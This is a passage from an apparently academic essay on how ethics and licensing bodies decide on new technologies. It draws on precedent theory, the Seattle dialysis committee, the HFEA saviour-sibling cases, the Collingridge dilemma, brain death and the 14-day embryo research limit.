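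The objection works against casuists who regard principles as only summaries of past verdicts, as Toulmin did in his 1981 essay *The Tyranny of Principles*. More moderate casuists reply that they never meant to do without principles. They hold that principles and verdicts correct each other, as in reflective equilibrium. Arras accepts this, and points out that doctors who have learned from experience to keep patients' secrets can treat confidentiality as a reason in a new case, although the principle began as a generalisation from old ones.

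According to the reply, comparison cannot start from nothing, but this doesn't mean that a committee must agree on criteria before it judges. Members who trained in the same profession may share a good sense of what is relevant without having written it down, and they may first put it into words when they face a difficult case. Comparison helps much less when members disagree about what is relevant. If half the committee thinks that unfairness to other students is outside its remit, members can't resolve whether to start from the exam drug by examining the stimulator more closely.

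### How an earlier decision limits a later one

Casuists compare cases but are free to change their minds. Courts in England and the United States are less free, since a judge must either follow an earlier decision or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, there is no consensus on whether or why arguments from precedent should have any force.

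In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), the legal philosopher Grant Lamond argues that precedents do not create rules, contrary to the common view that courts make rules much as legislatures do. In his account, the first court weighs the reasons for and against a decision in one set of circumstances, and later courts must proceed as if it weighed them correctly. One reason to doubt the common view is that lawyers routinely avoid a precedent by showing that their case differs from it, whereas a driver can't escape a speed limit by showing that her journey differs from the ones legislators had in mind.

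The American philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal theory, the reason model. It describes a case by its factors, each of which favours one side. The decision-maker picks a winner and gives one or more of the winning side's factors as the reason. This ranks the reason above all the losing side's factors taken together, and therefore above any selection of them. Adding more factors that favour the winner can only strengthen the reason. A later decision is permissible if it doesn't reverse any earlier ranking.

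Suppose a board reviews a brain implant with two relevant features. Surgeons can remove it without lasting effects, which counts for approval, and nobody knows whether it does harm over many years, which counts against. Call these features *r*, for reversible, and *h*, for unknown long-term harm. The board approves the implant because it is reversible, so it has committed itself to

{*r*} > {*h*}.

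A second company applies with an implant that is also reversible, has equally uncertain long-term effects and has no other relevant feature. The board could refuse it only because of the unknown harm, which would mean ranking {*h*} > {*r*}. That ranking would contradict the first decision, so the board must approve the implant, even if it has new members who would have refused the first one.

A third implant is reversible and its long-term effects are unknown, but it also gives off a signal that can disturb the pacemakers of people nearby (feature *t*, for the exposure of third parties). If the board refuses the implant because of the danger to third parties, it commits itself to {*t*} > {*r*}. This is consistent with the first decision, because the first implant endangered only the patient. The board may instead approve the third implant. It would then have ranked {*r*} above {*h*, *t*},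 and could not refuse the next implant with exactly these three features. It may not refuse the third implant solely because its long-term effects are unknown.

An earlier approval generally forces a board to approve a new device only if the new device has every feature the board relied on and no drawback that the earlier one lacked. Precedent therefore constrains a board least when a case has new features, and new technologies tend to have several. A board that wants to refuse a new device can nearly always find a drawback that earlier devices lacked. But unlike a board that judges ad hoc, it has to name the drawback and, in later cases, stand by its judgment that this drawback outweighs the features that favored approval.

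The reason a board gives for a decision also affects how much that decision binds it later. Suppose the first implant treated severe depression. If the board approves it simply because it is reversible, the board must later approve a reversible implant that improves healthy people's memories, unless that implant has some additional drawback. If the board's reason is instead that the first implant is reversible and relieves a serious illness, it can decide either way on the memory implant, which doesn't treat an illness. A cautious board will be tempted to include every detail of a case in its reason, and its decisions will then hardly bind it.

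Horty presents the model as a sensible way for many people, deciding at different times, to combine their values into a single ranking. But the model starts from a list of factors and the side each one favours, which amounts to a list of criteria, so Arras's objection applies here too. Precedent can replace prior agreement on how much each criterion weighs, but a board can't learn from it that interference with pacemakers is a criterion and the colour of the casing is not. The board can still add to the list as cases come in, so nobody had to think of pacemakers before the third application arrived.

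### Seattle's choice of patients

A committee in Seattle showed in the 1960s what can happen when people agree too easily on which features count. In 1960 a new device, a tube left in the patient's arm, allowed doctors to clean the blood of people with kidney failure week after week instead of only a few times. The city's new dialysis centre had far too few machines, and University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* describes the Admissions and Policy Committee that chose who would get a place. The county medical society had picked a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a labour leader, a government worker and a surgeon as a "microcosm of society-at-large". They were unpaid and anonymous. In November 1962 *Life* magazine reported that one patient in 50 would get a place, in an article reproduced on the kidney-medicine website NephJC.

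Doctors had already decided that dialysis worked and which patients were medically suitable for it, so the committee never judged the machine. John Darrah, a Lutheran pastor on the committee, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that he agreed to serve only after a doctor explained that the members would not be deciding who died, since all the candidates would die within weeks without treatment. A body that licenses devices has an easier task in one respect, because it does not have to reject one good device to approve another.

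Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011) lists what the members considered: whether a candidate had a job, dependent children, an education and a record of achievement, and whether he seemed likely to help others. They also assessed his personality and the strengths of his family. In effect, they judged each person's worth to society by the standards of people like themselves. Kidney failure can leave a patient unable to keep his job, so a committee that favours the employed may penalise the sickest patients for their illness.

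Following precedent, or even publishing their list, would not have made the members' decisions fairer. If they had preferred a married banker to an unemployed drifter one month, consistency would have required the same choice the next month. They needed somebody to challenge the list itself, for example by proposing that they draw lots among the medically suitable. Dialysis centres escaped the problem only when there was money to treat nearly everyone. Savage and Browne, in *Dialysis Rationing and the Just Allocation of Resources*, describe access as rationed by medical suitability and judged social worth until Congress passed the 1972 law that extended public insurance to patients with kidney failure.

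### The Hashmi and Whitaker families

Around 2001, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics in Britain, had to judge a use of technology for which it had no precedent. Clinics could already take a cell from an embryo a few days old and test it for an inherited disease before deciding whether to implant the embryo. Shahana and Raj Hashmi, from Leeds, wanted a second test, tissue typing, on the same cell. Their son Zain had an inherited blood disorder that a transplant might cure, and the test would show whether their next child would be a suitable donor. Doctors could then use blood from the umbilical cord, at no risk to the baby.

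The authority had recently consulted the public about testing embryos. The consultation began in November 1999 and the results came out two years later, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament. But the consultation paper never mentioned tissue typing, according to a commentary by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with genetics and infertility. So the authority drew up its rules when it had already received the Hashmis' request. It allowed tissue typing only where a clinic was already taking a cell to make sure that the new child would not inherit a disease.

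Unlike the Hashmis, the Whitakers did not meet this condition. Their son Charlie also needed a donor, but the authority refused in 2002 because the doctors had no inherited disease to look for in the embryos. Many people thought it arbitrary to give opposite answers to two families who wanted the same procedure for the same purpose.

The authority did nothing wrong by the standards of the reason model. Two features favoured the Hashmis: the procedure might save a sick brother (*s*), and it would spare the new child a disease (*d*). The possible risk to the new child from removing a cell (*u*) counted against them. The authority gave both *s* and *d* as its reason, so it had ranked {*s*, *d*} above {*u*}. Only *s* favoured the Whitakers, so the authority could rank {*u*} above {*s*} without contradicting itself.

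The dispute was about whether *d* was a relevant difference. The authority reasoned that the Hashmis' next child would get something in return for the risk, while the Whitakers' next child would run it only for a brother's benefit. The commentary replied that if tissue typing did not harm the Hashmis' next child, it was hard to see how it could harm the Whitakers'. The authority's reasoning is also weak because the test makes no embryo healthier. If a clinic finds the disease, it discards the embryo, and an embryo without the disease would have grown into a child without it anyway. On this view, the test benefits parents who want a healthy child, but the child who is born has run the same risk as the Whitakers' child would have and gained no more from it. The model can't settle that disagreement, because someone must first specify which features count.

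The next case concerned Joshua Fletcher, from Northern Ireland, who had a rare anaemia. Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA comes under pressure on saviour siblings* reports that his parents wanted tissue typing alone. Their doctor threatened to go to court if the authority said no. The authority could not easily distinguish the Fletchers' case from the Whitakers', which had the same features, so following its own precedent would have meant refusing again.

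Instead, the HFEA changed its policy on 21 July 2004, after a review that included research into public opinion. It decided not to distinguish between cases like the Hashmis' and the Whitakers', according to Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA allow PGD for HLA tissue typing*. Its deputy chair sent clinics revised guidance and promised a published summary of the authority's reasoning (Baldwin, 2004). The Fletchers were the first to receive permission under the new policy. Ram (2006) defends the policy in *Britain's new preimplantation tissue typing policy*.

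A body that could never overrule itself would have gone on refusing such families because of a distinction it no longer believed in. But overruling the earlier decision also meant that the Whitakers had been treated worse than the Fletchers only because they had asked two years earlier. The authority did at least change the policy for everyone, which gave later families something to rely on, although it still considered each application separately.

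Parliament had given the authority little guidance. Opponents of tissue typing challenged the authority in Britain's highest court and lost. According to BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"*, the judges held that the authority's discretion was wide enough to cover even the choice of embryos on social grounds, though they thought it unlikely to license that. So the law would have allowed the authority to approve or refuse the Whitakers' request, but its own policy prevented it from approving.

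### Boards that follow only themselves

The authority made one set of decisions for the whole country, while in the United States hundreds of universities and hospitals have their own review boards for research on people. For *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), the sociologist Laura Stark sat through hours of deliberation at boards across the country, according to Inside Higher Ed. She found that members often decide on a proposal by recalling how they handled a similar one. She calls these earlier decisions local precedents.

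Stark's interest began in 2002, as she described in The Wesleyan Connection's *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (2012), when she was taking the training her university required before she could interview people. The training manuals traced American research ethics to the Nuremberg Code, but the historians she was reading explained why the Code had had so little effect on medical research in the United States. A board deciding whether students may answer questions about drug use will find more help in what it told another researcher last spring than in the Nuremberg trial of the camp doctors.

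Local precedents save time and make a board more consistent with itself. They also help to explain why different boards reach different verdicts on the same study, which frustrates researchers who need approval from several. Under the reason model, this can happen without anybody making a mistake. Suppose two universities receive their first application for a reversible implant with unknown long-term effects. One approves it because it is reversible, and the other refuses it because of the unknown harm. Each must then treat all later implants of that kind the same way, so the two boards will keep disagreeing even if both follow precedent carefully. A researcher whom the second board turns down can't show that it has contradicted itself, and it never agreed to follow the first board's decisions.

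The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman has proposed that boards publish their decisions so that a body of case law can develop. *Ethics Outside the Box* quotes his argument that courts face similar ambiguities but avoid many pitfalls because they are more transparent and look for documented precedents. Publication would let applicants see how boards had treated similar proposals and ask why theirs were different, and it would help boards notice that they disagree. But lower courts agree as often as they do partly because a higher court can overrule them, and American review boards have no equivalent of a higher court. The University of Twente's central committee fills this role to a small extent within one university.

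Even a complete library of decisions would be of limited use to the first board that received an application for the implant that disturbs pacemakers. The board could look up how others had weighed reversibility against unknown harm, but it would have to decide for itself how much the danger to strangers mattered. Other boards might later follow its decision only because it came first.

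## Whether criteria can be fixed before a technology is understood

If legislators did not want the law on pacemaker interference to depend on which board met the problem first, they could set a criterion for every board in advance. They could adopt a rule, such as a ban on any implant whose signal exceeds a certain strength at one metre. Or they could adopt an open standard, such as telling boards to refuse implants that pose an "unreasonable risk" to bystanders, and leave each board to decide what is unreasonable.

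In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Under either approach, someone has to work out what speed is safe on a mountain road. An engineer can do it once, before the road opens, and post a limit of 50, or a court can do it after each accident under a law that only forbids driving too fast. A review body usually decides before a product goes on sale, so under a standard, an applicant learns what is required after designing the device and paying for the trials.

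Kaplow separates this question from how detailed a law is. A rule may be a single number or run to a hundred pages of exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely or with great care. People who say a technology is too complicated for rules often confuse the two questions. Complexity makes a rule longer and more expensive to write. Ignorance is a worse obstacle, because lawmakers cannot base a rule on knowledge that nobody has yet.

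### When a rule pays for itself

A rule takes more work to write than an open standard but less work to apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licensing authority would spend 300 staff-days writing a rule for brain implants and 5 days applying it to each application. Under an open standard, each decision would take 35 days because staff would have to work out afresh what counts as reasonable. After *n* applications, the authority would have spent 300 + 5*n* days with the rule or 35*n* days with the standard, so the rule saves time after ten applications. An authority that expects three applications in a decade would do better with an open standard, while one that expects hundreds would do better with a rule. If the authority follows its own precedents, later decisions under the standard will take less time, and it will take more than ten applications for the rule to save time.

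So far the calculation treats a rule written today as no less accurate than a careful decision on each case. With a new technology that is optimistic. An authority that set its signal limit before anyone knew which frequencies disturb a pacemaker would refuse some harmless implants and approve some dangerous ones. If these extra errors cost *e* staff-days per application on average (pretending that anyone could price them in such a unit), the rule pays after

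*n* = 300 / (30 − *e*)

applications. Errors worth 20 days put this off from 10 applications to 30. If they cost 30 days or more, they use up everything the authority saves by not deciding each case afresh, and the rule never pays, however many applications arrive.

The authority could also decide the first applications under the open standard and write the rule once it has learned from them. Suppose it expects 60 applications and would know enough after 15 to write a rule without the extra errors. The early rule would take 1,800 days, counting its errors, and using the open standard throughout would take 2,100. Waiting would take 1,050 days: 525 for the first 15 applications, 300 for the rule and 225 for the other 45 applications. Waiting would still take fewer days than the early rule if the authority needed 39 applications to learn enough.

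These sums leave out two things that matter to a review body. The first is advance notice, which isn't counted in the authority's staff-days, although Kaplow gives it weight. He points out that people can more easily find out how a rule applies to their plans, and so are more likely to follow it. A company that knows the signal limit can design its implant to meet it. Under an open standard, the company may learn only after five years of trials that the authority thinks the signal is too strong, and other companies may abandon good implants for fear of the same result.

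The sums are also valid only if the authority can survive its mistakes and learn from them. An authority that approves a faulty implant for 40 patients can withdraw the device and write a better rule, although people will have been hurt. But if it approves the release of an altered virus that then spreads around the world, a better rule will come too late to help. An average cost per case means little when one case could outweigh all the others. For technologies like that, even a crude rule may be better than an open standard that officials refine by trial and error.

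### Following a rule where it gives the wrong answer

Even a well-drafted rule gives some wrong answers, and the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that this is part of what makes it a rule. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy the customers. The ban keeps out an old dog that would have slept under the table, and lets in a man who shouts into his telephone. A waiter who admits every quiet dog is applying the ban's purpose, and the ban itself no longer affects what he does. On Schauer's account, a rule binds people only if they treat it as a reason to act even in cases where it fails to serve its purpose.

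Schauer still thought accepting a rule on these terms could be sensible. The waiter may be a poor judge of dogs, or too easily charmed by their owners, and would make more mistakes on his own than by following the ban. So the case for a rule depends on whether the people who write it would judge better than the people who apply it. For a familiar technology the writers often would, since they have more time and no applicant waiting for a decision. For a new one, they know less than the officials who will apply the rule ten years later, and those officials have to follow it even when they can see that it is mistaken. A legislator might accept this if she distrusted the officials enough, for instance because they depended on the applicants for their budget.

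### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British Royal Commission on the motor car at the start of the twentieth century worried above all about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. It could have imposed almost any rule on the few motorists of the time. Later governments understood much more about crashes, fumes and sprawling suburbs, but by then millions of people lived in places they could not leave without a car.

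This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In terms of the sums above, waiting reduces a rule's errors but makes the rule harder for the authority to enforce against people who already rely on the technology.

Neither half of the dilemma holds for every technology. People sometimes know enough early on and do nothing. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. More foresight would not have helped much there, because what was lacking was the will to act. ChatGPT is a milder example, since Stahl and colleagues point out that earlier information technology had already raised the worries about it. Late control is not always hard, either. Manufacturers had been using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for half a century when governments agreed in 1987 to cut their production,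 and the cuts worked, largely because chemists could supply substitutes. How hard a technology is to change seems to depend as much on whether people can replace it and who would lose money as on its age.

These examples show that the dilemma doesn't apply to every technology, but it remains a warning about many of them. A review body that has to act early can't tell whether the dilemma applies to the technology it is judging.

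#### Choosing what can be undone

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He thought better forecasting would do little good, and advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Several small power stations may be a better choice than one large one, even if the large one looks more efficient, because an engineer who finds a flaw in the first small station can change the design of the next.

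A review body can agree to favour reversible projects, demand monitoring and start small before it knows what a particular technology will do, because these criteria are about how to handle that ignorance. They will not decide every case. Surgeons may be able to remove a brain implant whose owner depends on it so heavily that removing it would wreck her life, and nobody can recall a dangerous method once a journal has published it.

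#### Provisional criteria

Another proposal is to fix criteria early but give them an expiry date. The European Union does something similar for individual medicines that patients need urgently. A conditional authorisation lasts one year, and to renew it the company must report on the studies it is still required to complete. A committee could likewise adopt a signal limit for implants for three years and commit to reviewing it against the evidence available by then. Applicants would know the test in advance and would know that it was provisional.

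The companies' incentives depend on what happens if the members cannot agree by the review date. Companies that dislike the limit have a reason to stall if it would lapse and make implants of any strength legal, but they will hurry to produce evidence if approvals would stop until the members agree on a new limit. Someone also has to collect that evidence in the meantime. Lukaševičienė and colleagues found that few European ethics committees have the staff or the mandate to follow a study once it has begun. Many would therefore reach the review date knowing little more than when they started.

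#### Precautionary defaults

A default determines what a review body does when the evidence is inconclusive. A precautionary default is to refuse the technology, or allow it only under tight restrictions, until someone produces evidence that it is safe. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weaker version. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

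The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. It forbids approving a vaccine that might have unknown side effects, but it also forbids refusing the vaccine, because refusal leaves people exposed to the disease. He seems right about the principle in its general form. A review body can avoid this objection if it refuses by default only when a technology risks one kind of harm, such as the permanent release of an organism that can reproduce, and states what evidence would lift that default. But to choose that kind of harm, its members must first compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting, which is a judgement about criteria.

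Scientists themselves set the best-known precautionary default in biology. In 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They agreed to match laboratory containment to the estimated danger of each experiment and to postpone the most hazardous ones. The estimates were partly guesswork, and the US National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines several times in the following years as the feared accidents did not occur. According to *Genome Editing among Bioethics and Regulatory Practices*, several scientists now want a new Asilomar for today's techniques. In 1975, most of the people who could do the experiments were academic biologists and many of them attended the meeting, an advantage that may be hard to repeat.

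### When a technology changes the standard

All these proposals assume that the committee's members know what they value and are uncertain only about what the technology will do. But a technology may also change what people value, which would lead later members to judge it by a different standard.

New technologies can change people's values, a process philosophers call technomoral change. *A Modest Art*, a study of privacy in home care, summarises the account of the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, who holds that acting morally in everyday life is mostly a matter of routine. A new technology can break a routine and make people notice a value they had never had to put into words, which they may then revise. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses* gives the example of a host offering a guest a cigarette. This might have seemed considerate in the 1960s,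 but it may seem thoughtless today because people's idea of caring for someone now includes caring about her lungs.

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, classify the ways technology changes morality. A technology can give people new options, alter their relations with one another, or change how they see things. Ultrasound scanning, for example, changes what parents see by showing them an image of the fetus, which they then interpret in moral terms. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their paper, adds that technology often affects morality through concepts. People may keep a principle but change the meaning of a word in it.

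#### The ventilator and the definition of death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors could tell that a patient had died because her breathing and heartbeat had stopped. When one stopped, the other soon did too. *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* recounts how the mechanical ventilator changed this by moving air through the lungs of patients whose brains had stopped working, which kept their hearts beating. In 1959 two French doctors called this condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. By the old test these patients were alive, so a doctor who switched off the ventilator might be killing them.

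Ventilators were already in use in many hospitals when a Harvard committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death in 1968. Its members were mostly doctors, joined by a lawyer, a historian and a theologian. Under their criteria, the patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement or breathing when doctors turned off the ventilator for three minutes, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the finding. Doctors had to repeat the tests a day later and exclude patients who were very cold or had taken sedatives.

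The committee wanted a new definition because these patients placed a burden on families and hospitals, and because the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Surgeons had transplanted the first human heart only months earlier, and a heart is most useful if it is still beating when they remove it. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected almost at once. He accepted switching off the ventilator and letting the patient die, but he thought nobody knew exactly where life ended, and he distrusted a definition that let surgeons keep the ventilator running to preserve the organs.

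Suppose that in 1950 a hospital ethics committee had adopted the criterion that surgeons may never take a heart from a living patient. Most transplant surgeons still accept that criterion, but the meaning of "living" changed after the ventilator came into use, much as the reply to Danaher and Sætra would predict. A committee can therefore fix its wording in advance and still find later that the wording permits something its members would once have called homicide.

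Jonas's suspicion resembles the worry behind the argument for prior criteria, that people who choose their criteria while judging will fit them to the verdict they want. The Harvard committee said openly that it wanted to make transplants easier. But the old criterion also had a fault unrelated to organs, because doctors could not use it to decide when to stop treating a patient who would never wake or breathe again. Keeping the old criterion because it came first would also have been a choice, and families would have suffered for it.

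The new definition has since run into problems too. American states adopted versions of a model law that counts a person as dead if her circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if her whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. *Death as the One Great Certainty* describes patients on machines that do the work of both heart and lungs. Read literally, the law might count such a patient as dead if she has permanently lost her own heart and lung function, even while she is awake and talking to her family.

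#### Whose standard to use

If technologies change standards, judging them by the standards people will hold later would make approval far too easy. People tend to accept what they have grown used to, so widespread use alone could be enough to justify a technology. Opinion may also turn against a technology, as it did with cigarettes because researchers found out what smoking did to the body. People who had learned this had a better reason for their new view than familiarity. A committee that expects opinion to change can ask what would cause the change. If people would approve of a device only because they could no longer manage without it, their future approval is weak evidence that it is acceptable.

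### The fourteen-day limit

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is a good test of these arguments, because a committee set it decades before anyone could grow an embryo that long. In 1984, six years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that no embryo be kept alive for research beyond 14 days. Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which stops research at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and it usually appears at about two weeks. After that an embryo can no longer divide into twins, so some people regard the streak as the start of a single individual.

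Warnock admitted that another number might have worked. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep records. She denied that her committee had picked the number at random. The committee set the limit at around two weeks because of the primitive streak, and it named a specific day so that an inspector could check compliance.

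For more than 25 years, the 14-day limit on embryo research did not restrict researchers in practice. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, notes that there was no scientific prospect of sustaining an embryo for that long until 2016, when two papers described embryos that laboratories had kept alive for 12 or 13 days before stopping. The rule had been easy to agree on partly because nobody had to give anything up, as the first half of Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. It was also useful while no laboratory could reach it, because politicians could assure worried voters that embryo research had an end point.

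#### Rules that outlive their definitions

The number has lasted better than the definition of the embryo it applies to. The 1990 Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an empty egg. Making a human embryo this way would involve no fertilisation, and in 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover such embryos. Parliament hurriedly passed another law against implanting cloned embryos. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and Britain's highest court agreed in 2003. It held that legislators had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because they knew of no other way to make one. The judges applied the rule to cloned embryos by reading it in the light of its purpose. On Schauer's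 account, this departs from the rule as written, though few people would have wanted them to do otherwise.

Scientists can now also use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm. In *Gene Editing Is Now Outpacing Ethics*, the ethicist Jeantine Lunshof describes clusters of human cells in the Harvard laboratory where she works. They began as skin cells and organised themselves until they showed features of a primitive streak. She and her colleagues had no word for them and, after long deliberation, settled on "synthetic human entities with embryo-like features." A limit counted in days from fertilisation can't be applied to these entities because no fertilisation took place, and the streak may appear on a different schedule or without the rest of an embryo.

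The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks it would be disproportionate to extend the existing rule to these models, and reports that a similar reading of the law in Australia has effectively halted such research there. It wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproductive purposes, and set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which a regulator tries out forms of oversight on a small scale. The proposal combines a few fixed prohibitions with an open standard for everything else. The council also warns that models might one day develop a capacity to feel pain, and urges the government to act while the techniques are at an early stage. Until it does, British researchers have only a voluntary code of practice from 2024.

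#### Relaxing the limit

In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited research without setting a new limit. It asked national academies and regulators to discuss the matter with the public, and said that where the public and the law supported such work, a specialised review could consider whether each project was justified. In Kaplow's terms, the society replaced a rule with an open standard. If saving effort were the only aim, that would make sense, because few laboratories can grow embryos for so long and a rule would be applied too rarely to justify the work of writing it. But the society gave up the feature Warnock cared about, a limit anyone can check by asking whether an embryo is 15 days old, for a judgement that takes an expert committee.

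British law is stricter than the guidelines and has not changed. Researchers now destroy embryos on the fourteenth day because the law requires it, whereas in the past the embryos would have died anyway. HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, has recommended that Parliament extend the limit, and BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* says the regulator proposed 28 days in 2024. In a speech published by HFEA, its chief executive said some opponents reject all research on embryos, while others accept the present limit but think scientists should learn more about the first 14 days before anyone extends it.

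The proposed 28-day limit is based largely on what researchers need, whereas Warnock's 14-day limit was based largely on what an embryo is. *Human embryo research*, by the London law firm Bristows, calls the third and fourth weeks of development a "black box" about which scientists know very little. After that, they can learn more from tissue that women donate following a miscarriage or an abortion. Supporters can add that a 28-day embryo's nervous system is too undeveloped for it to feel anything. Still, an opponent may fairly ask what would stop the limit from moving again if researchers found a use for the fifth week.

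A limit can be revised and still have been a real limit, because finding that a rule is inconvenient is different from finding that it has greater drawbacks than anyone had reason to expect when it was set. Warnock's committee could not weigh the benefits of research in the third week against the embryo's status, since nobody could do that research at the time. Danielle Hamm, the director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, said when it began its review of the 14-day limit that the fundamental ethical considerations may be largely unchanged since 1990, but that the state of science and changing social norms could affect how people weigh them. If she is right, the criteria from the 1980s are still sound and the dispute is over the threshold.

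Britain was not close to a decision at the end of 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026) quotes a health minister as saying in January that the government was "continuing to engage" with the regulator on changes to the law. In HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), prepared for a debate in June, the regulator told peers that much of the 1990 Act remained fit for purpose but other parts were increasingly out of date. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which had consulted more than 100 members of the public at a citizens' summit, planned to publish its final report in the autumn. Its web page *Public dialogue*, last changed on 3 December, still treated whether to revisit the rule as an open question.

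The Dutch relaxed a different restriction on 10 November 2026, when their Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then, scientists could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were already too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. The new law keeps the 14-day maximum, although the Health Council of the Netherlands had advised extending it to 28 days. With a majority of three, the sponsors probably had little room to loosen both restrictions, and keeping a familiar limit may have helped reassure doubtful senators.

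Britain might have avoided some of this if the 1990 Act had required Parliament to reconsider the limit on embryo research once a laboratory came within a few days of it. The review would then have begun in 2016 without anyone having to campaign for it. But voters in 1990 may have accepted the research because the limit sounded permanent.

### Borrowed templates

A body that reviews a new technology usually takes over the criteria of an older field, and these may not fit. Critics have made this complaint about synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. After the American geneticist Craig Venter announced in May 2010 that his institute had made a bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome, President Obama asked his bioethics commission to examine the field. The commission reported that December. It saw no need for a moratorium or new laws, and offered five principles.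 Two of them, "public beneficence" and "justice and fairness", plainly come from the Belmont Report.

The Belmont principles were meant to protect research participants. A biologist who redesigns a bacterium in a flask has no participants to ask for consent. The people at risk are those who might be exposed if the organism escaped or if somebody used the same methods to make a weapon, and a committee would not learn about them from a form about volunteers. Seedall and colleagues found the same mismatch between the principles and the people at risk in climate engineering.

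The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett, who worked with an American synthetic biology centre, made a more general criticism in *Designing Human Practices* (2012). Ethicists in the Human Genome Project had studied the social consequences of a science whose goals other people had already set. Rabinow and Bennett argued that this arrangement did not suit synthetic biology, because its practitioners were still deciding what to make and why, and ethicists who waited for the consequences would miss the decisions that mattered. They tried working alongside the scientists instead, but by their own account the results were disappointing because the scientists had little incentive to change what they did.

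Lunshof also works in a laboratory and recommends that other ethicists do the same. She thinks that lines in biology are "lines in the sand" which the next discovery washes away, and that ethicists can develop the right concepts only by seeing the work early and firsthand. The proposal for the field in *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* (Paleri and Hens, 2026) also includes ethicists embedded among scientists. An embedded ethicist will understand the technology better than a committee that meets once a month, but she also depends on the goodwill of the people whose work she assesses. Lunshof warns that such assessments must not become a way of manufacturing justifications.

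Other ethicists doubted that synthetic biology needed new criteria. In 2008, Erik Parens, Josephine Johnston and Jacob Moses of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, asked whether anyone needed a "synthetic bioethics". They noted that people had raised much the same questions about genetics, nanotechnology and brain science, and that inventing a separate ethics for each field wasted effort. Although Lunshof has doubts about fixed lines, she agrees that gene-editing technologies have changed more than the arguments about them.

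The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Parens and his colleagues mostly discussed values, such as avoiding harm and sharing benefits fairly, which do carry over from one field to another. The critics' complaint is strongest against the specific questions that reviewers ask. *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics* (Kurtoğlu, Yıldız and Arda, 2024) describes a field that extends from giving existing organisms new properties to creating living ones from non-living parts, with uses in medicine, farming and national security. A committee could apply the same concern about harm to all of these, but a template from medical research would contain only the question of whether a cell therapy is safe for the patient. The committee would also need to ask whether a modified soil bacterium can spread and whether a published genome would help someone build a weapon.

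## What the members of a committee must agree on

Once a committee knows what to ask about a new technology, its members still have to agree on a decision, but they can do so for different reasons. Suppose a company wants to test a modified soil bacterium that digests spilled oil, on a fenced plot beside a refinery. The committee's economist votes for the trial because she expects it to do more good than harm. The lawyer votes for it because everyone living nearby has consented. The ecologist believes people should leave the natural world as they found it, and he votes for the trial because the bacterium dies in the first frost. All three approve the trial, although each thinks the other two based their votes on the wrong considerations.

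### Sharing a verdict without sharing a theory

Sunstein named this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He was writing about the law, where people often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. The three members do this if they stop arguing about whether nature has its own value and ask whether this bacterium can survive a winter. The National Commission's members did much the same when they agreed on recommendations but not on the reasons for them.

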